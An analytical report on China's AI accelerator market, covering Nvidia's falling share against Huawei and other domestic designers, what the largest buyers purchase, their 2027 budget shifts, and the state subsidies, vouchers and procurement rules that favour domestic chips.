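Both counts come from the market research firm IDC, and Reuters published them. For 2025, IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards (circuit boards that carry AI chips), according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Nvidia had 55% of them, AMD 4% and Chinese designers 41%. Huawei shipped 812,000, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin about 116,000 each. For January to June 2026, TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives shares of 7% for T-Head, 5% for Cambricon, 4% for Kunlunxin and 3% for Hygon, another Chinese designer.

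Nvidia's 678,000 units in the first half of 2026 were 44% below the same months of 2025, so it must have shipped about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025 and 1 million in the second, assuming that IDC counted the same products in both reports. Over the same three half-years, Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to about 500,000 and then to 572,000. Its growth had slowed by 2026, which fits a company that already sells every chip it can get made. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 and Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, so Huawei replaced only about half of what Nvidia lost.

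Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, described a much steeper fall. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In 2025 he said the share had dropped to zero. His figure differs from IDC's 55% for the same year because he was speaking about what Nvidia could sell directly to Chinese data centres at that moment, while IDC counted the whole year, including months in which Nvidia could legally sell the H20.

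IDC's 34% for early 2026 is harder to explain. Nvidia said in an August filing that it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market, and it had earned nothing there from the H200 by the middle of the year. IDC did not say which products made up the 678,000 chips, or whether they included banned ones such as the B200, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Cards designed for desktop workstations are probably a large part, since Chinese internet companies were buying them for AI work and Nvidia may not count them as data-centre products. Leftover stock and chips that arrived by indirect routes could make up some of the rest.

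Other analysts give different numbers. In 2025 the brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall from 66% in 2024 to 55%, according to Longport's *Chinese Regulators Question Nvidia Orders But Alibaba And ByteDance Keep Buying*. That matches IDC's later count, but probably by coincidence, because Bernstein has since put the 2025 share at about 40%. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng 2026) gives figures from the research firm TrendForce, which measures the market for AI servers and separately counts the chips that internet companies design for themselves.

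| Period | Analyst | What the share measures | Nvidia | Huawei | Chinese designers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Bernstein | AI chip market, unit not stated | 66% | – | – |
| 2025 | IDC | Cards shipped | 55% | 20% | 41% |
| 2025 | Bernstein, later estimate | AI chip market, unit not stated | About 40% | About 40% | – |
| 2025 | TrendForce | AI server market | 34%, with all other foreign suppliers | – | 66%, of which 20 points are internet companies' own chips |
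| January–June 2026 | IDC | Accelerators shipped | 34% | 28% | At least 47% |
| 2026, forecast | Bernstein | AI chip market, unit not stated | About 8% | About 50% | – |
| 2026, forecast | TrendForce | AI server market | 21%, with all other foreign suppliers | – | 79%, of which 23 points are internet companies' own chips |

The estimates differ most on Huawei's 2025 share, which is 20% in one row and 40% in another. Different measures could explain the gap, since sales value and computing power give an expensive Huawei processor more weight than a cheap Nvidia card, while a count of cards treats them equally. IDC's count is the easiest to interpret, but it probably overstates Nvidia's position in 2026 if many of the cards were small.

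These shares also cover only hardware inside China. When ByteDance rents a cluster of Nvidia chips in Malaysia, the cluster adds nothing to Nvidia's Chinese share, although ByteDance's models may depend on it. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market therefore understates how much Chinese AI companies rely on its chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, similarly distinguishes overall sales from the training of the most advanced models.

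### What each large buyer uses

Alibaba relies most on its own supplier, T-Head, which was the second-largest Chinese vendor in 2025. Alibaba recently launched the Zhenwu V900, a processor that China Money Network describes as "touted as China's most advanced domestic AI chip". Because Alibaba also rents out computing, it can use T-Head chips for outside customers as well as for its own models. Baidu has a similar arrangement with Kunlunxin on a smaller scale.

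Tencent buys domestic chips from Huawei and from Enflame, a start-up that it backs. ByteDance has the widest mix of chips, using its own designs and buying from Huawei and Cambricon, though little is public about how many of its own it uses. The start-ups DeepSeek and Z.ai are reportedly building data centres with large numbers of Huawei chips, according to China Money Network's summary.

A company that designs its own chip can tailor it to the work the company does most, such as answering chatbot questions or ranking videos, and pays no outside designer's profit margin. It is also less exposed if officials in Washington or Beijing object to a particular Nvidia model. But it still needs a foundry to make the chip, so it still has to wait for manufacturing capacity.

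Tencent's stake in Enflame gives it other reasons to buy Enflame's chips. As a made-up example, if Tencent owned a fifth of a supplier that made 40,000 yuan of profit on a 100,000-yuan chip, 8,000 yuan of that profit would belong to Tencent, so the chip would in effect cost Tencent 8% less than it would cost a buyer with no stake. That saving is too small to make a poor chip attractive. Two other benefits are probably larger. A big, reliable order helps the start-up raise money, which increases the value of Tencent's stake, and a shareholder who is also the main customer can ask for design changes and perhaps for priority when chips are scarce.

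A second supplier also gives Tencent leverage in negotiations with Huawei, which rents out computing and so competes with Tencent's cloud business. Tencent would have all these reasons even without an instruction from Beijing. Enflame chips in its data centres still add to the domestic share, however, and an outsider who sees only the total may attribute it to state pressure. An outsider could also make the opposite mistake and see only commercial motives, because Tencent may value its stake in Enflame partly as insurance against future orders from officials.

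### The budgets for 2027

Reuters reported on 2 December 2026, citing four unnamed people, that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives (carried by AsiaOne as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). The four people linked the change to the new US restrictions, which threatened an important source of computing power for the three companies, and to closer US scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China.

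Tencent had planned to spend 30 billion yuan, about $4.4 billion, on Nvidia. According to Radar Digital's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance shift to Chinese chips* (2026), a secondary account, it was considering moving up to half of that to domestic suppliers. That would leave at least 15 billion yuan for Nvidia, so Tencent was not planning to stop buying from Nvidia even under the new rule.

The US rule on overseas rental took effect on 19 November, and within two weeks the companies were revising their plans, with no new Chinese order reported in between. Given that timing, the US rule probably prompted the revision, but there is reason for some caution because people close to a Chinese company run less risk by blaming Washington than by blaming their own government. Nvidia's halt to Hopper shipments in the same weeks may also have contributed. One obvious alternative was to bring in the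 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, but Beijing had already blocked that.

A revised budget is also only a plan. Some of the money may go unspent or pay for chips that arrive in 2028, because Huawei and the other designers cannot fill the orders they already have.

### Workstation cards as a substitute

The same three companies had placed large orders with Nvidia only six weeks earlier. Reuters reported on 20 October that they had ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion at about $11,400 each. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reproduces the report, which cites two people for the orders. Two of Reuters' sources said orders from all of China exceeded six million cards, though another said Nvidia had told them it could make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027.

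The RTX PRO 5500 is made for workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers and film studios use. It has 84 gigabytes of graphics memory and as many processing cores as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090 (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*). The H200 has 141 gigabytes of much faster HBM. Nvidia's workstation cards also lack the fast direct links that join its data-centre chips, so they suit inference on modest models much better than large training runs. According to Radar Digital, Chinese companies are turning to desktop chips for training too, which is plausible for smaller models and would be a sign of how short they are of better chips.

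The companies put up with these drawbacks because the card is among the most powerful Nvidia products they can still buy under the US rules, and because it runs the CUDA software their programmers already use.

One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. On 4 November Bloomberg reported that deliveries over the next few months would total tens of thousands of cards, about 1% of the orders. The two estimates can both be right if the larger one covers a longer period. The order totals of $35 billion and $70 billion in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, which relays the Bloomberg story, probably cover different groups of buyers, although the article presents them as an increase over time. The $70 billion is close to what Reuters had already reported for the whole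 country (six million cards at $11,400 each, or $68 billion), while the $35 billion was for three companies.

These orders overstate what the companies would pay for. A buyer who expects to receive only a tenth of an order has a reason to ask for ten times what it wants. If the three had ordered equal amounts, Tencent's share would have cost nearly $12 billion, more than two and a half times the 30 billion yuan it had planned to spend on Nvidia chips. Something similar happened in 2025. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year, and other outlets picked up the report through *Chinese firms place $16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* (Priyanka.G, 2025). Longport equates these orders with a stockpile of up to a million chips, but the same article puts Nvidia's first-quarter H20 sales at only $4.6 billion.

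The orders are good evidence of preference even if only a tenth of the six million cards are counted, because 600,000 is still more than Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. Prices are further evidence. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Planned Latest China AI GPU Will Sell Like Hot Cakes* summarises a Reuters report that in 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance were willing to pay up to $24,000 for the B30A, a stronger chip that Nvidia was planning for China. The same article cites brokers who found that small and medium-sized Chinese developers preferred Nvidia for its software and for how well its chips work in clusters.

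### Private companies and the state sector

The large internet companies pay for their own hardware, can move work abroad, and lose customers quickly if their models are slow or poor. It makes sense for them to treat a request from officials as one consideration among several, as they did in 2025. They stayed interested in the H20 after officials discouraged them from buying it, and even the later order to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D does not seem to have lasted. China Money Network lists that card among those Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have been acquiring, although its summary is second-hand and some of its other figures are garbled.

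The head of a state telecoms operator is in a different position because the government appoints them. They are following policy if they buy a slow domestic chip, but may have to explain buying a fast American one. Local governments' computing centres faced similar pressure in 2025, when many projects came with what Khaleej Times calls implicit directives to "buy Chinese". It would also make little sense for a provincial centre to move abroad, because its purpose is to have computing in the province.

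Procurement documents suggest that China's state sector has not given up Nvidia. Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) designed around the H100, H200 and H800. According to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars, the buyers include universities, regional computing centres and ventures backed by local governments. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) reports that the centre, a national facility, continued to obtain Nvidia products although Washington had restricted supplies to it by name.

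The $3 billion includes buildings and power systems, and it combines plans with signed contracts and finished sites, so it does not measure chip purchases. One project in the northwestern province of Gansu was expected to receive thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether they arrived. Some of the plans may also predate the November 2025 order against foreign chips in state-funded projects, and their owners may have to redesign them.

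Still, the documents make it hard to argue that state buyers prefer domestic chips. A local computing centre needs tenants, and tenants whose code runs on CUDA will ask for Nvidia, so its managers and ByteDance have much the same commercial reason to want Nvidia. They differ in how much they would lose by refusing to follow policy. The published market shares do not separate private from state-owned buyers, so it is impossible to say how much their purchases differ.

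### Taking away one pressure at a time

One way to separate the causes is to imagine a buyer in 2026 and remove a single pressure while leaving the others in place.

Without Chinese direction, the large internet companies would have imported hundreds of thousands of H200s, since they had asked for more than 400,000. Domestic designers were already sold out and would have lost few sales at first. If 400,000 H200s had entered the mainland in the first half of 2026 on top of everything IDC counted, Nvidia's share would have been about 45% instead of 34%. The difference in computing power would have been larger, because an H200 is far more powerful than a workstation card. State-funded centres would presumably have gone ahead with the Nvidia systems they had planned. Chinese direction therefore had a large effect in 2026, but even without it Nvidia's share would have been far below 95%.

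If Washington instead lifted its controls and Beijing changed nothing, companies could rent Nvidia's newest chips abroad without limit, and Tencent would have had little reason to spend its 30 billion yuan. Within China, officials would probably ration the B300 as they rationed the H200. The clearest evidence of the US controls' effect is from April 2025, when the US licence requirement alone stopped H20 sales. The chip had been selling in large quantities, and no public Chinese campaign against it had begun. First-quarter orders exaggerate normal demand, though, because buyers were probably stocking up for fear of a ban.

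Over a longer period, the effects of US controls and Chinese direction are harder to separate. Beijing wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, but the US controls gave officials a much better argument for it and gave Chinese designers customers who would otherwise have bought Nvidia. Some of what now looks like Chinese direction is a delayed effect of the US controls. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) lists the US limits on Nvidia's range alongside Beijing's support for local chips and its import approvals. This is a fair list of causes, but it leaves out that the US limits partly produced the other two.

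The merits of the chips are the hardest factor to isolate, because Washington decides which Nvidia chips Chinese ones must compete with. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C does arithmetic about five times as fast as Nvidia's H20 but has slower memory, so a buyer could reasonably choose it for some work without pressure from Beijing. The 910C would lose to the H200. Analysts cited by ChinaTechNews.com consider Huawei's newer Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures, and DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Ascend chips. Phelix Lee of the research firm Morningstar sees this as a sign that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's, but does not expect "an abrupt switch".

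Without intervention from either government, Nvidia would probably keep most of the training market and lose part of the inference market. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own use even though they are free to buy Nvidia's, and Alibaba and ByteDance would have the same reasons to do so. Part of the 20% that TrendForce attributes to internet companies' own chips would therefore exist in any case. It is more doubtful that Huawei would have its current share. Chinese buyers are trying to order twice as many workstation cards as Nvidia can make, which suggests that they did not move to Huawei mainly because its chips were better value.

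## The subsidies: who pays, who receives and how much

Besides using orders and requests to influence what companies buy, the Chinese state spends money to build chip factories and lower companies' bills. The channels range from a national fund of 344 billion yuan to a Beijing district that refunds part of what start-ups pay to rent computing power. The published sums are hard to add up because much of the money buys shares that the state can later sell, some of it appears in more than one total, and some has only been discussed.

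### What counts as a subsidy

A subsidy is the amount by which the state's terms for a company are better than the market's, so it can be much smaller than the sum the company receives. A grant of 100 million yuan is a subsidy of the full 100 million. But if a state bank lends the same amount at 2% when a lender looking only at the risk would charge 5%, the subsidy is 3 million yuan a year.

By this definition, a state fund gives no subsidy when it buys shares at the price private investors pay and expects the same return. A guaranteed order is not a subsidy either if the buyer pays the going price, although it makes the seller's income more certain. The 80% domestic quota in the draft data-centre plan would guarantee orders in this way. A purchase ban costs the state almost nothing, because the burden falls on the buyer, which must give up a chip it preferred. DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026),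 in *China’s Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, argue that Beijing is moving from direct spending towards such mandates, which spread the cost over companies. Adding up the subsidies therefore leaves out part of the policy's cost.

The most systematic estimates come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Because governments report their subsidies poorly, the OECD uses the accounts of large companies to count grants, income tax concessions and below-market borrowing. For borrowing, it compares the interest a company pays with what a comparable borrower would pay on the market. Lenders may charge a state-owned company little interest because they expect the government to rescue it. If the comparable borrower is chosen using a credit rating that already assumes a rescue, the estimate misses part of the subsidy.

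Subsidies are even harder to measure in share purchases than in loans. A loan contract states an interest rate, but shares come with no promised return, so the researcher has to estimate what the state fund expected and what a private investor would have demanded. A high return does not rule out a subsidy. China's main chip fund reported a return of 125% on its first phase between 2014 and 2019, according to DiPippo and colleagues, but it may still have financed factories that private investors would have refused at the time.

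The OECD database does not yet include below-market equity, a serious gap for semiconductors because chip companies rely more on equity and less on debt than steelmakers do. Even without such equity, subsidies to chip companies based in China came to nearly 10% of their revenue in 2021 and 2022, compared with a worldwide industry average of just over 2% over two decades. An earlier OECD study that did include equity, *Measuring distortions in international markets*, put government support for 21 large chip companies at more than $50 billion between 2014 and 2018. It also found that below-market debt and equity were concentrated in one jurisdiction.

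In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, the Chinese economists Zhu and Guo dispute the emphasis on subsidies. They studied more than 5,300 listed companies and found that emerging industries receive only a minority of government subsidies and do not depend especially on debt. Both findings can be true without contradicting the OECD. A small industry can receive a small share of all subsidies and still receive a lot for its size, and low debt is to be expected where the state helps by buying shares. Their sample also leaves out Huawei, which is not listed.

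Estimates of China's industrial policy spending across the whole economy depend heavily on method. DiPippo and colleagues cite one estimate of at least 1.7% of GDP in 2019 and another, from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), of about 4% in 2023. The second is higher mainly because the IMF valued cheap credit and land more fully and assumed that unlisted companies receive support at the same rate as listed ones. The data may not improve, since many Chinese companies that used to itemise their grants now publish only a total.

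### The Big Fund

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is the main national vehicle for state investment in chips. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase in 2014, 204.1 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The total is 687 billion yuan, or about $96 billion. The Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder in the third phase, and six big state banks pledged a third of that phase's capital. Other shareholders in the fund have included the China Development Bank, the state tobacco company and China Mobile.

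The fund usually takes minority stakes. Brokers estimated that at least 60% of the first phase went into chip manufacturing and about three quarters of the second phase went into wafer factories. In 2020, Big Fund vehicles invested $2.2 billion in a single SMIC plant. The fund has also invested in memory-chip makers, which are relevant here because AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2023 it put 14.56 billion yuan into Changxin Xinqiao, for a third of the company's registered capital, and about 13 billion yuan into YMTC.

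DiPippo and colleagues describe the third phase as aimed at chipmaking equipment and design. Equipment is a sensible target, because the US controls also restrict the machines that a new factory needs. In January 2025, the third phase and a partner also set up a national AI investment fund with 60 billion yuan. Some of that money comes from the third phase, so the two funds' totals overlap.

The 344 billion yuan is registered capital, the amount the shareholders have committed to pay in. The third phase is due to run until 2039, so payments and investments may be spread over many years. The fund publishes little and has no website, so it is hard to tell how much of the money has reached factories.

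### Local funds and private partners

Provinces and cities run similar funds, called guidance funds, in which a government provides the first money, sets priorities and leaves professional managers to find co-investors. DiPippo and colleagues count more than 2,100 of them by 2024, up from fewer than 100 a decade earlier. Commitments passed 13 trillion yuan by 2025, but the funds had invested only about half of that. The total includes the Big Fund and covers every favoured industry, from electric cars to medicine.

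The funds often invest on strict terms. More than half of the local funds required start-ups to buy back the state's shares if they missed a target for revenue or a stock-market listing, which makes the investment much like a loan. A typical fund also aimed to recover its money within six or seven years, while a company developing difficult hardware may need 12 to 15. Many funds must invest in their own province, even if the best chip designer is elsewhere.

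Newer funds are meant to invest for longer, and they mix public and private money. In June 2026 a group led by the memory maker CXMT set up a chip fund of 3.91 billion yuan. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu* gives the shares: 30% for a CXMT subsidiary, 29.4% for an investment company in Guangdong, 20% for a fund under the Shanghai government, 10.2% for an Alibaba affiliate and 7.7% for AMEC, which makes chipmaking equipment. The Shanghai share is about 780 million yuan, so counting the whole fund as state money would be an exaggeration, although some of the other shareholders may also have state owners. A month later, the insurer China Life was preparing a chip fund of about $737 million, according to Feng (2026), *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*. China Life is state-owned, but much of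 the money it invests belongs to policyholders.

### Tax relief, cheap credit and easier listings

Chip companies can receive tax holidays lasting several years, and companies certified as high-technology pay 15% profit tax instead of 25%. Since 2023, all qualifying companies have also been able to deduct two yuan from taxable profit for each yuan they spend on research. A chip designer that pays the 15% rate and spends 1 billion yuan on research saves an extra 150 million yuan in tax. A designer that makes a loss, as many young AI chip companies do, saves nothing that year.

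Tax breaks are now larger than direct subsidies. DiPippo and colleagues estimate that listed companies outside finance received about 308 billion yuan in tax breaks in 2025 and about 182 billion in direct subsidies. Both have fallen since peaking in 2022, despite the large new chip funds, and direct subsidies fell most steeply for industrial and IT companies. Local governments have lost much of their income from land sales, and Beijing has tried to stop them from outbidding each other for factories.

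Cheap credit comes mostly from state banks. The central bank encourages it through relending, which means lending to banks at a low rate so that they make particular kinds of loans. A 500-billion-yuan relending programme from 2024 supports innovation and new equipment in many industries. Local governments also sell industrial land cheaply. The International Monetary Fund found that manufacturers paid roughly two thirds less than other buyers for comparable nearby plots.

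AI chip designers can also raise money on the STAR Market, which the Shanghai exchange opened in 2019. It accepts companies that have not yet made a profit if their technology qualifies as sufficiently advanced. Moore Threads and MetaX, two designers with a history of losses, listed there in December 2025. This is state support only in a loose sense, because regulators decide who may sell shares but investors provide the money and take the risk. The proceeds therefore do not belong in a total of subsidies.

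### The package reported in December 2025

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that officials were considering new incentives for the chip industry worth 200 billion to 500 billion yuan ($28 billion to $70 billion). Its unnamed sources said the amounts and recipients were still undecided, according to Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *China Mulls Up To $70 Billion Chip Incentives Amid Growing US Rivalry* (2025) adds that the money would come on top of existing support. At the upper end, the package would exceed the third phase of the Big Fund.

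It is not publicly known whether the government approved this money. In September 2026 the authorities released a five-year plan for electronics manufacturing that makes "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" the top priority for building industrial strength, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The plan is good evidence that chips remain a priority, but not that this money exists.

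A similar report from 2022 gives reason for caution about the 2025 package. OODA Loop's *China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms* relayed plans for a package that would start in early 2023 and refund 20% of the cost when Chinese companies bought domestic chipmaking equipment. Beijing announced no programme of that size in the first quarter of 2023. Parts of it may have gone ahead under other names. Parts of the 2025 package could too, and outsiders might then never be able to match the spending to the report.

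### Cheaper electricity for domestic chips

Support for chip users is smaller and mostly local. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that local governments had increased subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for some of China's largest data centres. Deccan Chronicle's *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* (2025) names ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the intended beneficiaries. The subsidies were offered in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, and only to data centres that used domestic chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips*. Both articles rely on the same Financial Times report.

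The discounts came after technology companies complained to regulators that chips from Huawei and Cambricon used more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, according to the newspaper report quoted in Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025). Officials had just told these companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip, so the subsidy partly compensates them for a cost the state had imposed.

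No known published rule contains the condition about domestic chips. Inner Mongolia's government set out its policy on electricity for data centres in a public document in 2024. The document promises low prices to data centres in a cluster near the regional capital, calls for at least 80% of their power to be green, and encourages them to sign multi-year contracts with wind and solar producers. Its section on electricity does not mention whose chips they use. Officials may have added the reported discount later without publishing it. Power is also cheap in the region because it has a lot of wind and few people, so part of the low price is not a subsidy.

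There is no published total, but a rough calculation gives the scale. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about 350 million yuan at an assumed price of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour. A 50% discount would save that data centre about 175 million yuan a year.

### Computing vouchers

A computing voucher refunds part of what a company pays to rent AI computing. Several cities publish their rules, which makes vouchers the best-documented support for users. Beijing's guide for 2026 applicants covers rentals between 8 September 2025 and 31 March 2026 and has four rates:

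- Certain AI research institutes can recover up to 50%, with a limit of 30 million yuan.
- Companies with large projects on the government's priority lists can recover up to 20%, with a limit of 5 million.
- Open-source projects can also recover up to 20%, but only up to 1 million.
- Developers of newly registered models can recover up to 10%, with a limit of 300,000 yuan.

Because of the limits, the voucher covers only a small share of a large developer's computing costs. If a company with a qualifying project spends 25 million yuan on computing, it gets back 5 million, or 20%. If it spends 500 million, it still gets back 5 million, or 1%.

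Districts may add their own money. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, for example, has a budget of 100 million yuan a year and refunds up to 30% of rental costs, with a limit of 20 million yuan per company, according to its *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*. Five companies receiving the maximum would use up the budget. The city caps support from all levels of government at 50% of a contract's approved cost, so it evidently expects some companies to combine vouchers.

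The city of Beijing's rules also deny subsidies for computing equipment that national departments have explicitly declared a security risk or advised against using. This could exclude Nvidia's H20, about which officials raised security concerns in 2025, though it is unclear whether a private request to a few companies would count as an explicit statement. The clause does not name any company or require domestic chips.

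Shanghai appears to be more relaxed about foreign chips. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) sets no condition on the chips' origin. Its sample forms list rentals of Nvidia's A100 and H100 beside Huawei's Ascend 910B, and the sample usage record shows a job on 128 Nvidia A800s. These samples do not prove that the city has paid such claims. But officials issued them in April 2026, five months after the reported order against foreign chips in state-funded data centres, and are unlikely to have chosen them if vouchers were meant only for domestic chips. The city seems to care more about attracting AI developers than about which chips they rent.

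Shanghai provides 1 billion yuan a year in computing vouchers, according to GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026). The city also offers separate vouchers for buying training data and for using other companies' models. Voucher schemes are still spreading. The Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission (2026) put province-wide rules into force on 6 August and encouraged cities in the province to write their own.

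### The price advantage in government tenders

Under a State Council notice of September 2025, government purchasers favour domestic products. According to Shanghai's instructions for applying it, when domestic and other products compete, the purchaser deducts 20% from the domestic bid before comparing prices, but still pays the full price if that bid wins. If a domestic supplier offers servers for 115 million yuan and a foreign one for 100 million, the purchaser treats the domestic bid as 92 million, chooses it and pays 115 million. The extra 15 million is the subsidy, and it comes from the purchaser's budget.

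The rule defines "domestic" by where a product is made, whereas AI chips are usually called domestic because of who designed them. The finance ministry will set minimum shares of Chinese-made components for each type of product. Until those apply, a product qualifies if manufacture or assembly in China turned its parts into something genuinely new, and guidance from the finance and industry ministries confirms that factories in bonded zones count. A server assembled in Shenzhen around Nvidia chips would therefore seem to qualify. A supplier of several products can also claim the 20% on its whole bid if qualifying products make up at least 80% of its costs, which leaves some room for imports.

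Other rules, such as the approved lists for state offices, probably do more than the preference to keep Nvidia out of government tenders. The preference also does not cover the largest state buyers of AI chips, state-owned enterprises such as China Mobile, because their purchases do not officially count as government procurement. State-owned enterprises bought about 38 trillion yuan of goods and services of all kinds in 2022, compared with 3.5 trillion for government bodies.

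### Where one yuan ends up

A subsidy can change prices, so the company that receives it does not always keep the benefit. If sellers cannot supply more, subsidized buyers bid against each other and the seller gains, but buyers can keep most of the benefit when sellers have stock to spare.

SMIC first spends the Big Fund's investment on buildings and machines. Most of the money spent on Dutch or Japanese machines leaves China, while money spent on machines from AMEC supports a Chinese toolmaker. SMIC's factories are almost full, so it has little reason to charge Huawei less, and the gain stays with SMIC and its shareholders, including the state. Huawei benefits later if the investment gives it more chips. Tax relief on research goes more directly to chip designers, provided they make a profit.

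The electricity discount goes first to the company that runs the data centre. When Alibaba trains its own model in its data centre, it is both the cloud provider and the AI developer. When it rents the chips to a start-up, it can keep the discount as long as computing is scarce and the start-up can't rent it for less elsewhere. Huawei may also capture some of the discount by charging more for its chips. If the discount makes a domestic chip worth 10,000 yuan more to every buyer and Huawei already sells every chip it makes, it can raise its price by up to 10,000 yuan and still sell them all.

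The value of vouchers is more likely to stay with the AI developer, because they cover too little of the market to push up rents much. Beijing also requires that the developer and its supplier be unrelated and that the price match the market, so that they cannot inflate a contract and share the refund. In a government tender, the extra money goes to the winning bidder, usually a server maker. The chip designer's share depends on whether the server maker can choose between several chips.

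### The sums side by side

| Programme | Sum in yuan | Status | Overlaps and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase (2014) | 138.7 billion | Committed; investment period over | Shares, not grants |
| Big Fund, second phase (2019) | 204.1 billion | Committed; amount spent unclear | Shares, not grants |
| Big Fund, third phase (2024) | 344 billion | Committed; amount spent unclear | Runs to 2039 |
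| National AI investment fund (2025) | 60 billion | Committed | Partly money from the third phase |
| All guidance funds | More than 13 trillion | Committed; about half invested | All industries; includes the Big Fund |
| Cash subsidies to listed companies, 2025 | About 182 billion | Spent | All industries outside finance |
| Tax breaks for listed companies, 2025 | About 308 billion | Revenue given up | All industries outside finance |
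| Central bank relending (2024) | 500 billion | Committed | Loans, in many industries |
| Reported chip package (2025) | 200–500 billion | Under discussion when reported | Approval unknown; may overlap with later programmes |
| Electricity discounts | No total | Reported as in effect | Varies by province |
| Shanghai computing vouchers | 1 billion a year | Announced | May pay for foreign chips |
| Beijing development zone vouchers | 100 million a year | Announced | Can combine with city vouchers |

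Adding up the column would give a meaningless number. Even the third phase of the Big Fund, the AI fund and the upper end of the reported package cannot simply be added together. They come to 904 billion yuan, but this counts some money twice and includes up to 500 billion that may not exist. The table excludes the 2 trillion yuan planned for national data centres because it is mainly for building infrastructure, and the state firms that run the sites would expect to earn income from them.

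Fortune describes the 344 billion yuan third phase of the Big Fund as roughly equal to the US CHIPS Act, which offered $53 billion in incentives for making chips in the United States. The US programme was designed to give mostly grants, whereas the Big Fund receives shares in return for its money. If the fund accepted a return five percentage points below what private investors would demand, the subsidy would be about 17 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) for each year that the full sum was invested. If the factories failed, the state could lose the full sum. The OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies* finds that subsidies have risen relative to chip companies' revenue in most regions in recent years but remain higher in China.

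The Big Fund is large compared with the companies it supports. SMIC's 2025 revenue was $9.3 billion, according to DW, or about a fifth of the fund's third phase. Public money looks smaller compared with the budgets of the internet groups. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than the Big Fund's third phase will invest over 15 years. A year of Shanghai's computing vouchers would cover one thirtieth of what Tencent had planned to spend on Nvidia in 2027.

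## What subsidies do to the cost of using domestic chips

A chip that costs half as much as its rival but does a third of the work is the more expensive of the two, because the buyer needs three of them to replace one. A sensible buyer therefore looks at the cost of useful computing:

cost per unit of useful computing = (yearly share of the purchase price + electricity + software porting and upkeep) ÷ (peak performance × share of the peak achieved in practice)

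The yearly share is the price divided by the number of years the company uses the chip. Peak performance is the speed on the maker's data sheet, which no real service reaches all the time. An electricity discount lowers one term in the numerator, while better software raises the last term in the denominator.

Four years is a reasonable time to use a chip for a company that can buy newer ones freely. At the rates of progress Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate, an Nvidia chip released four years after another does 16-bit arithmetic about seven times as fast and costs about 1.7 times as much. A Chinese company that cannot buy the newer chip may keep the old one longer, which spreads its price over more years. According to LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), the H20 was still in wide use in August 2026.

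### How little the electricity bill matters

If a chip costs 200,000 yuan, lasts four years and draws 1 kilowatt around the clock, its purchase price works out to 50,000 yuan a year. At 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs another 4,380 yuan a year. Halving the electricity price would save 2,190 yuan a year, or about 4% of the total.

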